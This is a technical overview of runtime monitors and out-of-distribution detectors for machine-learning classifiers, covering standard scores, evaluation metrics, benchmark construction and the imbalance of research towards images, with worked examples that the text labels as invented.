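# Runtime monitoring of language, tabular and time-series models

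## What does a runtime monitor do, and how is it judged?

A runtime monitor runs beside a deployed machine-learning model and raises an alert when there is reason to distrust a prediction. The model might route messages to the departments of a bank, grade loan applications or look for faults in the vibration of a pump. Its developers will have tested it before release, but only on inputs they thought to collect. An ordinary classifier must also give every input one of the labels it knows, and it often assigns that label a high probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when fed random noise.

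A monitor usually does not modify the model. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) make this a condition in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, their survey of monitors for cars and robots. Because the model is unchanged, nobody has to retrain it, and any certification it has already passed stays valid.

### Where a monitor looks, and what follows an alert

An input monitor checks the data before the model processes them, for instance by comparing a new table row with the ranges in the training table. An internal monitor checks the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer, especially the embedding, the vector of numbers that represents an input. A simple internal monitor records the lowest and highest value of each number over the training data and raises an alert when a new input produces a value outside that range. An output monitor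 checks the prediction and its confidence.

Schotschneider and colleagues point out that each position has a weakness. Input monitors catch gross anomalies but miss subtle ones. Internal monitors can require a lot of computation. Output monitors require little and don't need access to the model's internals, but networks tend to assign high confidence to wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs, where the monitor is needed.

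Whatever data it uses, a typical monitor computes a score and compares it with a threshold. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods on images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write the score for an input x as S(x) and raise an alert whenever it reaches a threshold λ.

An alert is only useful if someone has decided what happens next. The system can reject the input, refer it to a person, or fall back on something simpler. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the examples of a food classifier that should reject a selfie and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver. As a fallback, a lender might apply a fixed rule, and a pump controller might drop to a low speed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want developers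 to settle the response at deployment, in a plan that covers the immediate action, the assessment of the alert and the repair of whatever caused it. All of these responses are disruptive when the alert is false. When readings arrive in a stream, the operator must also decide how much suspicious data justifies an alarm.

### Three targets

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an input can cause problems for a model. It can fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the developers intended the system to work. It can be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it meets those conditions but comes from a different distribution than the training data, whereas an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same one. Or it can be out-of-model-scope (OMS), meaning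 that this particular model gets it wrong, even if the input looks ordinary. The paper applies these categories to a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing, but they also apply to other data. The examples in this section are invented.

| Model | Breach of the ODD | OOD input | OMS input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: routes English messages to a bank's card, transfer or loan desk | A message in Portuguese | An English message about a product launched after training | "The card people told me to ask you about moving money", which the model sends to the card desk |
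| Table: grades loan applications from private persons | An application from a company | A private applicant whose pattern of income appears nowhere in the training records | An applicant with unremarkable entries whom the model puts in the wrong risk class |
| Time series: finds faults in a pump running at up to 3,000 revolutions per minute | The pump running at 4,000 | A permitted speed, but a new type of bearing with its own rhythm | A familiar vibration in which the model overlooks a fault |

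A fixed rule is often enough to check the ODD, using for example a language check, the applicant-type field or a speed sensor. Detecting OOD inputs requires a statistical comparison with the training data. OMS inputs are hard to identify because nobody can list them without knowing the right answers. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, the message about the new product is also OMS, but only if the model misroutes it.

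Dario and colleagues also propose a stricter scheme that classifies monitors by the signal they read. Under this scheme, an OOD monitor may use only the input and data about its circumstances. A monitor that reads the model's internal values or outputs is an OMS monitor, because an odd internal value could come from a strange input or from the model processing a normal one incorrectly. OMS monitors therefore include those that track features, confidence, uncertainty (for example, disagreement among several models) or consistency between predictions, as well as most of what the literature calls OOD detectors, including all four scores described below. The older name persists because researchers mostly test how well these scores separate ID from OOD inputs, but a score that does this well is not necessarily good at catching errors.

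Their runway experiment applied the three monitors in sequence. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third compared the detector's final-layer values with the ranges seen in correct detections. Without monitors, the detector erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors, on 9.7% of all images (the "safety gain"), and missed the rest, on 10.5% (the "residual hazard"). They also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images (the "availability cost"). Dario and colleagues consider such availability too low for safety-critical use.

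### Kinds of shift

Researchers divide the differences between training data and later data into two kinds. One is covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the set of correct labels stays the same. It is usually defined more strictly: the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. The standard example is a system trained on daytime photographs and used at night. Hodge and colleagues also list a fault that matters more for tables and sensors, in which one software module reports a temperature in Celsius and another expects Fahrenheit. This fault fits the looser definition, because no new label has appeared, but it fits the stricter one less well, because a recorded 30 now means different weather and so different labels.

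Under semantic shift, the model receives inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. Formally, the test labels and the training labels do not overlap. An example is a question about job vacancies sent to the bank's three-desk classifier.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that it should not, since machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data and a model ought to recognise a familiar object in new lighting. The survey by Yang and colleagues agrees for most tasks but makes exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious model may have to refuse any input that departs from its training distribution. The answer seems to depend on the application. For example, a bank wants its classifier to handle misspelled messages, while a pump operator wants an immediate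 alert if temperatures are recorded in the wrong unit.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, so they are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the image benchmark, near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in semantics, while far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) makes much the same distinction. For the bank's classifier, a question about travel insurance would be near-OOD and a football report far-OOD.

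The line between near and far OOD is not firm. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define "near" by meaning, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Part of the gap between near and far results on that benchmark therefore comes from how the groups were chosen. It can also be unclear what counts as a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is unclear whether a cat is OOD.

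### Four standard scores

The scores below are post-hoc, meaning an engineer computes them from a trained model without retraining it. Two use the logits, the raw numbers fⱼ that a classifier produces for each class j before turning them into probabilities. The other two use the embedding z.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the probability of the predicted class, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline:

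MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A low value suggests an unusual input or a wrong answer.

**Energy** uses the same logits but keeps information that the probabilities discard. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, with an adjustable temperature set to 1, as

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A high energy suggests an OOD input. Energy is related to the MSP by log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ. Adding ten to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged and lowers the energy by ten. The MSP therefore measures only the top class's lead over the other classes, while energy also reflects how strongly the input activates the known classes overall. Liu and colleagues give an example in which an ID image and an OOD image had nearly the same softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

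**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an embedding lies from the centre of the nearest class, scaled by how widely the training embeddings vary in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding μⱼ of each class and one covariance matrix C, shared by all classes, that records the variation around those means. The squared distance is

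M(x) = minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

Lee and colleagues negate the squared Mahalanobis distance, so high values mean familiar inputs. Suppose a class has its centre at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the second point is much more unusual for this class.

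**k-nearest-neighbour distance** makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length 1, measure the distance from the new embedding to each training embedding, and take the k-th smallest:

rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training embedding. The method was designed to avoid the Mahalanobis approach's assumption that the embeddings in each class follow a normal distribution. A statistical test on real embeddings rejected that assumption.

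### From scores to a grade

Suppose the bank's classifier receives ten messages, five ID and five OOD. All numbers in this example are invented. The logits are listed in the order card, transfer, loan. For both scores, a lower value means a more unusual input.

| Message | Origin | Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My card is blocked | ID | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6.01 |
| Has my transfer arrived? | ID | 1, 5, 1 | 0.96 | 5.04 |
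| What does a car loan cost? | ID | 0, 1, 4 | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| I want to pay a friend abroad | ID | 2, 4, 1 | 0.84 | 4.17 |
| Can I repay early by card? | ID | 2, 2, 3 | 0.58 | 3.55 |
| Do you sell birthday cards? | OOD | 4, 0, −1 | 0.98 | 4.02 |
| Move my appointment to Friday | OOD | 0, 2, 0 | 0.79 | 2.24 |
| Is your Leeds branch hiring? | OOD | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 2.41 |
| Who won the match last night? | OOD | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 1.68 |
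| The lift is broken | OOD | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 1.86 |

If the monitor raises an alert when the MSP falls below 0.70, it flags three of the five OOD messages and one of the five ID messages (the one about early repayment), a false alarm rate of 20%. An energy monitor with a threshold of 3.60 has the same false alarm rate but catches four OOD messages. Both miss the message about birthday cards, in which one familiar word produces a confident answer.

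These rates change with the threshold, so researchers also want a measure that doesn't depend on it. They usually use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten messages form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID message. The OOD message scores as more unusual by MSP in 19 of them: one pair for the birthday cards, four each for the appointment and the Leeds branch, and five each for the match and the lift. The AUROC is therefore 19/25 = 0.76 for MSP, compared with 24/25 = 0.96 for energy.

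The other common measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%. Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so readers need to check. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so theirs is the share of ID inputs the monitor flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs. With five messages of each kind, no threshold gives exactly 95%, so this example uses 100%. An MSP threshold that accepts all five ID messages also accepts three of the five OOD messages, a false positive rate of 60%. One that flags all five OOD messages also flags four of the five ID messages, a rate of 80%. The MSP scores are the same in both cases, and AUROC does not depend on which class is positive.

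AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. If one message in a thousand is OOD and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, staff will read about 50 false alerts for each true one, regardless of its AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of positives.

On real data, the energy score's advantage is smaller than in the invented example, and its size depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used six other image datasets as OOD data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, switching from MSP to energy cut the average share of OOD images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC for photographs of textures fell.

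The distance scores perform just as unevenly. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance let through 29.2% of OOD images on average and Mahalanobis distance 37.9%. On photographs of house numbers, however, Mahalanobis distance let through only 9.2%, against 28.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the methods they compared was best overall. On near-OOD images, nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than the MSP with CIFAR-10 as the ID data (90.6% against 88.0%) but a lower one with ImageNet-1K (71.1% against 76.0%).

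### Two ways to build a test set

All these figures depend on which OOD inputs the experimenter chose. One convention is to use a whole dataset as ID and an unrelated dataset as OOD. The other is to train the model on some classes of a single dataset and use the remaining classes as OOD.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested both designs on text. For the first, they trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews, and the MSP separated these from customers' product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. For the second, they trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a set of newsgroup posts and held out the other five. The AUROC was 75%. Held-out classes are not always harder to detect, since the MSP reached an AUROC of 95% on Reuters news stories with 40 subjects for training and 12 held out.

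The film-review experiment also tested short snippets by professional film critics, and the AUROC was 94%, almost the same as for product reviews. The snippets were still about films, and the classifier's two labels, favourable and unfavourable, still applied, but the length and the kind of writer had changed. A high AUROC in the first design may therefore mean only that the detector responds to where the data came from, through length, style, formatting or, with photographs, image processing. Zhang and colleagues excluded two image datasets from their benchmark because visible artefacts made the OOD images easy to identify. Experimenters also seldom state what they mean to test. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes and criticises OOD benchmarks for not specifying which they measure. *Revisiting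 Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) attributes some trivial benchmarks, and other practically impossible ones, to the same vagueness about "semantic shift".

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who built an OOD set with the source held constant. ImageNet-1K is part of a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and they drew 31,807 images of 637 other classes from it, after removing classes that overlap with the original thousand. They then compared detectors on 13 networks. The AUROCs of the four standard scores, in percent, were:

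| Score | New classes, different source (OpenImage-O) | New classes, same source (ImageNet-OOD) | New classes (ImageNet-OOD) against sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

When the source is matched, all four scores drop and energy's lead over the MSP shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.1. The drop alone is weak evidence, because the classes also differ between the two test sets. The last column is stronger evidence, because every value is below 50, which means each score tends to rank a sketch of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. Yang and colleagues found a similar tendency after matching images by their distance from the nearest training image, as measured by a separate network. Three newer detectors, including energy,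 still flagged restyled pictures of known classes more readily than photographs of new ones.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no input is in-distribution for it and a sound detector should score at chance. The detectors scored at chance on the same-source set of new classes, but above chance on blurred photographs and below it on noisy ones. A detector can evidently react to surface properties of an image, such as blur and noise, even when the network is untrained.

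Holding out classes removes most of this problem but creates others. Yang and colleagues needed 20 hours of manual selection because different labels can cover the same pictures, such as violins and violas, or scuba divers and their breathing apparatus. Splitting a small dataset also leaves few classes on either side, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrepresentative of real use. As a compromise, they pair whole datasets that share an origin. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one larger collection of small images, so either can serve as near-OOD data for the other without a large change of source.

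## Why has so much of the research been done on images?

Researchers have developed most runtime monitors and OOD detectors on images. In a survey, Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitors published between 2019 and 2024, all of which work on camera images or LiDAR (3D laser scans). Eight of the 16 papers include experiments on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The list alone doesn't prove that most monitors were developed on images, because the survey covers only perception and would exclude, for example, a monitor for loan applications.

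Surveys with a wider scope also lean towards images. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, summarise 24 methods in a table with keywords. Only two have the keyword "various data domains": the MSP baseline and outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a separate collection of outliers. The keywords are a rough guide, since a method without this one may still work on other data, but 13 of the 24 methods appeared at computer vision conferences. Yang and colleagues start their survey from visual recognition and leave out contextual anomalies (values that look odd only in their context), which they associate with time series. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare seven surveys, including their own. They describe two as reviews of methods for language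 and none as a review of methods for tables or time series.

The best-known toolkit, *OpenOOD*, contains only image benchmarks. One of the nine uses photographs of industrial products, some with defects, and the other eight use handwritten digits, CIFAR or ImageNet. The six benchmarks in the later version by Zhang and colleagues are also all for image classification. The theory isn't limited to images, though. Zhang and colleagues define OOD data in a way that applies to any kind of input, and one of their examples is a model that rates film reviews and receives a sentence about an unrelated subject.

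### How the benchmarks narrowed

In 2016, early in the field's history, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline on text and speech as well as images. Their text tasks included classifying documents and labelling each word's part of speech. For a labelling model trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the MSP separated words in these articles from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for words in weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. For a speech recogniser trained on English, the AUROC was between 98% and 100% when they added background noise from places such as streets and restaurants, and 85% for Chinese speech. They recommended that later researchers test on film reviews and tweets as well as digits and CIFAR, because "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well to other architectures and datasets".

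Much of the later work did not follow this advice. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), whose title limits the problem to images, introduced ODIN, an early and influential improvement on the baseline. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability. The pixel changes tend to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. In the paper's headline result, ODIN reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The first step works for any classifier with logits, but the second has no direct equivalent in text, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts.

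Pairs of image datasets then became the usual test. Yang and colleagues give CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as an example of an academic benchmark. *OpenOOD* reported that by 2022 detectors were scoring above 99% on some benchmarks, so further gains there meant little. It added harder image datasets, and Zhang and colleagues followed with larger ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (June 2026) still uses OpenOOD's CIFAR and ImageNet collections and calls them the standard suites.

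Researchers probably use images partly out of habit. Anyone who tests a new detector on the standard image datasets can compare it with about 40 others, but to make the same comparison on insurance claims, they would have to rerun all the others. Each paper that uses the standard datasets also makes them more useful for the next one.

### What could explain the imbalance?

Several causes could explain why images took the lead, though habit is not one of them. Most of these causes explain the neglect of one or two of the other kinds of data (language, tabular and time-series), but not all three. The most direct evidence is for the supply of ready-made test data.

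According to Salehi and colleagues, earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this by using one existing public dataset as OOD data for another. This is easy with images because an experimenter can shrink any photograph to the size a network expects and quickly see whether it shows an aeroplane. Some cleaning is still necessary, but it is manageable. For example, the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues leaves out 1,203 pictures from one OOD dataset because they overlap with CIFAR.

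A model trained on one table usually can't be tested on rows from another, because the columns differ. A loan table might have columns for income and age, while a hospital table has columns for blood pressure and diagnosis. Sensor recordings have a similar problem, because machines differ in how many sensors they have and how often they take readings. Text is about as convenient as images. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (natural language processing) that researchers can hold out classes from any text classification dataset or combine different collections of text. The difficulty of getting test data therefore helps explain the lack of work on tables and time series, but not the lack of work on text.

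Shared pretrained networks gave images a further advantage. A post-hoc detector needs a trained model, and anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues left the 1.2 million ImageNet training images unchanged so that researchers could use any such network without retraining it. The availability of these networks can't have started the trend, since Hendrycks and Gimpel trained small networks of their own, but it reduced the work needed for each further experiment.

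The history of research on text and tables fits this explanation. Lang and colleagues describe a 2020 comparison in which pretrained language models were the best at detecting OOD text, while older kinds of text model often did worse than chance. Pretrained models have since become the usual basis for text detectors. Tables got shared models later. These tabular foundation models make predictions for new rows by reading a labelled table as context. *CCD* (2026), a paper from November, concerns OOD detection for these models. A single paper is only weak evidence that shared models attract this kind of research.

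Demand from transport is another plausible cause. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses self-driving cars, driverless regional trains and avionics as its motivating examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, on monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

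*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on demand for monitoring. It reviewed 100 academic studies and 36 other sources, such as company blogs, tool documentation and preprints. Of the academic studies, 26% concerned cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and only a few concerned healthcare or finance. Academic studies gave safety violations as a reason for monitoring more often than the other sources did (17% against 8%), and a model's gradual loss of accuracy less often (13% against 28%). Most sources in both groups named no area of application, so the true share of each area could be quite different.

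Demand from car makers explains the research on perception monitors better than it explains the research on OOD detectors in general. A self-driving car has to locate several objects in one scene. Dario and colleagues note that researchers designed most OOD detectors for image classification, which gives a whole picture one label, and have proposed very few for object detection. If researchers had been responding to car makers' needs, one would expect more work on object detection.

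Engineers may also need learned monitors more for images than for tables, because simple rules work less well on images. A conventional safety monitor compares measurable quantities, such as speed or distance, with limits that experts have set. Dario and colleagues explain that this is hard in computer vision, where neural networks have no straightforward alternative. Cheng and colleagues note that while the system is running, nothing can directly confirm that a pedestrian it has detected exists. A monitor has to look for errors indirectly, by comparing the prediction with another sensor, physical laws, earlier predictions or the network's internal values.

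A simple rule can reject an age of 240 in a table without any machine learning. The monitoring techniques that Naveed and colleagues collected include many such checks, including counts of missing values and of entries in the wrong format. These checks probably made learned monitors seem less urgent for tables, but they miss a lot. For example, an applicant aged 19 can't have 25 years of work experience, but both values pass a range check on their own columns. Cheng and colleagues describe the same problem inside a neural network, where two internal values can each be normal while the pair is not. The availability of simple rules also doesn't explain why text has been studied less than images, because no simple rule checks whether a message has an unfamiliar meaning.

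Some detectors rely on changes to an image whose effect people can see. In one family of methods that Salehi and colleagues review, the experimenter applies geometric transformations, such as rotations, to the training pictures and trains a network to recognise which one was used. The network tends to do this less well on unfamiliar pictures, so the detector uses poor performance as a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. Another method, CutPaste, cuts a patch out of a picture and pastes it back in to imitate a defect. Equivalent changes are hard to think of for a loan application, where swapping the income and the age would produce a meaningless record.

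The ease of distorting images is probably a minor cause, because none of the four standard scores requires distorted inputs. Other data can also be distorted usefully. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an additional detector on speech with artificial noise, then tested it on recorded background noise and on Chinese speech. Its average AUROC was 97%, compared with 80% for the MSP. Lang and colleagues even consider text easier to distort than images. Replacing phrases can produce good artificial OOD sentences if the experimenter filters them carefully, whereas adding noise to pixels has had limited success.

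There is little evidence that private data held back research in finance and medicine, although banks and hospitals have obvious reasons not to publish their records. Salehi and colleagues' remark about proprietary datasets concerns anomaly detection for deep classifiers in general, and Naveed and colleagues do not investigate why they found so few studies of healthcare and finance. Companies in these industries may also have monitors they never write about.

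Tables also pose a technical obstacle. Decision trees, especially in large ensembles, have long been among the strongest models for tables, but a tree sorts rows by comparing one column at a time with a threshold and does not compute an embedding. Without embeddings, an engineer who wants to use Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance has to measure distances between rows using the original columns. The MSP can still be used with many tree models, because it needs only the class probabilities they provide.

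The sources offer only indirect evidence that this mattered. Of the entries that Naveed and colleagues recorded, 32.4% used supervised deep learning, 14.0% used traditional supervised learning (which includes tree ensembles and simpler methods such as logistic regression), and 45% did not specify a technique. These figures suggest that monitoring research favours neural networks, but they don't show that missing embeddings are the reason. Naveed and colleagues attribute the emphasis on deep learning to its widespread use in cyber-physical systems.

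### Related work under other names

A good objection to all of this is that much of the work on other data goes by other names. Salehi and colleagues trace a definition of outliers back to 1969, and the isolation forest, a common outlier detector for tables, dates from 2008, so both predate the 2016 baseline. Yang and colleagues identify five closely related fields that have developed in isolation: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, outlier detection and OOD detection. A count of papers about "OOD detection" misses most of the work in the other four, as well as work on intent detection and drift.

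These fields overlap with runtime monitoring to different degrees:

| Name | Typical data | Question | Main difference from a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope intent detection | Messages to a chatbot | Does this request match anything the system can do? | Almost none |
| Outlier detection | Tables | Which rows in this collection differ from the rest? | All rows are available at once, and there may be no deployed model |
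| Anomaly detection | Sensor readings, transactions, computer logs | Does this depart from normal behaviour? | The target is abnormal behaviour, which the deployed model may handle correctly |
| Drift detection | Data arriving at a deployed model | Have recent inputs changed as a group? | It usually judges groups of inputs, so it can't say which prediction to distrust |

For text classification, the gap is largely due to differences in terminology. A chatbot's intent classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed set of requests, and out-of-scope detection finds the messages that match none of them. Out-of-scope detection is therefore a form of semantic shift detection. The 2019 dataset CLINC150 contains 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Lang and colleagues call intent classification the most common application of OOD detection in dialogue systems, so anyone who looks only at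 the OpenOOD benchmarks will underestimate how much work there is on text.

Some of the gap in text research is real, though. Lang and colleagues described their 2023 survey as the first to focus on OOD detection in language, and they left an experimental comparison of the methods to future work. Most detectors adapted from computer vision assume that the model chooses from a fixed list of classes. A model that translates or summarises produces a sequence of words instead, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In a conversation, the meaning of a message may depend on earlier messages, while most image models process one picture at a time.

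Drift detection is well established, but it compares sets of data rather than checking individual inputs. A common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares a column's distribution in recent and older data. It can show that this month's loan applicants have higher incomes than last year's, but not which application the bank should refer to a person. Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in the data does not always affect a model's performance. The fields are separate enough that they excluded papers that only present a new drift or OOD detection method from their review, on the grounds that such papers do not connect the method to the wider monitoring process.

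Engineers can reuse methods from outlier and anomaly detection. For example, they can monitor a model's inputs by fitting an isolation forest to the training table and scoring each new row as it arrives. The experimental results are harder to reuse, because an experiment without a deployed model can't show whether alerts coincide with a model's errors.

An anomaly detector may use the wrong definition of an unusual input for monitoring a model. Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise worn bearings in a pump. An anomaly detector should flag a worn bearing because the pump is not healthy, but a monitor for the classifier normally should not, because worn bearings were in the training data and the classifier can identify them. If the monitor raised an alert every time, it would wrongly signal to operators that the classifier's predictions were unreliable.

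Some work on time series does go by the name of OOD detection. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is a recent example, and it cites a time-series detector from 2023 and TS-OOD, a comparison of such detectors. For both time series and tables, the most important experiments combine a deployed model, new inputs of known origin and a record of the model's errors. It is hard to tell how rare these experiments are, because the broad review by Naveed and colleagues does not sort studies by type of data and leaves out the papers that propose new detectors.

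## Does flagging unusual inputs catch wrong predictions?

A monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily catch a model's errors, because models also make mistakes on familiar inputs and are often right on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. This mainly changes the test, since the same score can detect either unfamiliar inputs or errors. Experimenters count how many errors (out-of-model-scope, or OMS, inputs) the monitor catches instead of how many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

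One argument for detecting errors rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is that errors are easier to define. In an experiment used to support this, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as CIFAR-10 test images were brightened in steps. It isn't obvious at which step the images become OOD, but it is much clearer whether a prediction is wrong, provided someone has labelled the data. A monitor that flagged every image at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

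### What would a perfect OOD detector miss?

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ID image datasets with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. They tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios.

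They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew where each image came from. In the tests with new classes, it caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case, and it missed errors only on ID images. It did worse on the altered and attacked images, where it also discarded many correct predictions.

The 93% figure depends heavily on the share of OOD inputs in the test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7.5% of ordinary inputs and on every input from a new class. If the two kinds are equally common, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/1.075 = 93% of the errors. If only one input in a hundred belongs to a new class, it catches 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.075) = 12%. The experiment may therefore understate how many errors OOD detection misses in systems that rarely receive inputs from new classes.

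Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on the test. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training embeddings and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs.

If a monitor is meant to catch errors, it may also help to leave misclassified images out of the data used to fit it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and fitting a monitor to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and its precision stayed at about 68%.

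### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

Research on selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer, uses the risk–coverage curve to measure how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) explains that coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is usually the error rate among them. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for accepting an input varies. If the score ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, the risk stays at zero until coverage equals the classifier's accuracy, because up to that point the system accepts only correct predictions. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) gives an ImageNet example in which this point is at 84% coverage.

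In this example with invented numbers, the bank's three-desk classifier receives 1,000 messages. It routes 850 correctly and misroutes 100. The other 50 are OOD messages that belong to none of the desks, so it gets all of them wrong. Monitor A measures each message's distance from the training messages, and monitor B measures the classifier's confidence. Each monitor sorts the messages into three levels of suspicion.

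| Suspicion | A: OOD | A: misrouted ID | A: correct | B: OOD | B: misrouted ID | B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Medium | 8 | 22 | 170 | 15 | 35 | 150 |
| Low | 2 | 68 | 630 | 10 | 20 | 670 |

If ties count as half, A separates OOD from ID messages with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for B. The risk–coverage curve puts them in the opposite order:

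| Messages accepted | Coverage | Errors let through by A | Errors let through by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 150 (15.0%) | 150 (15.0%) |
| Medium and low suspicion | 90% | 100 (11.1%) | 80 (8.9%) |
| Low suspicion only | 70% | 70 (10.0%) | 30 (4.3%) |

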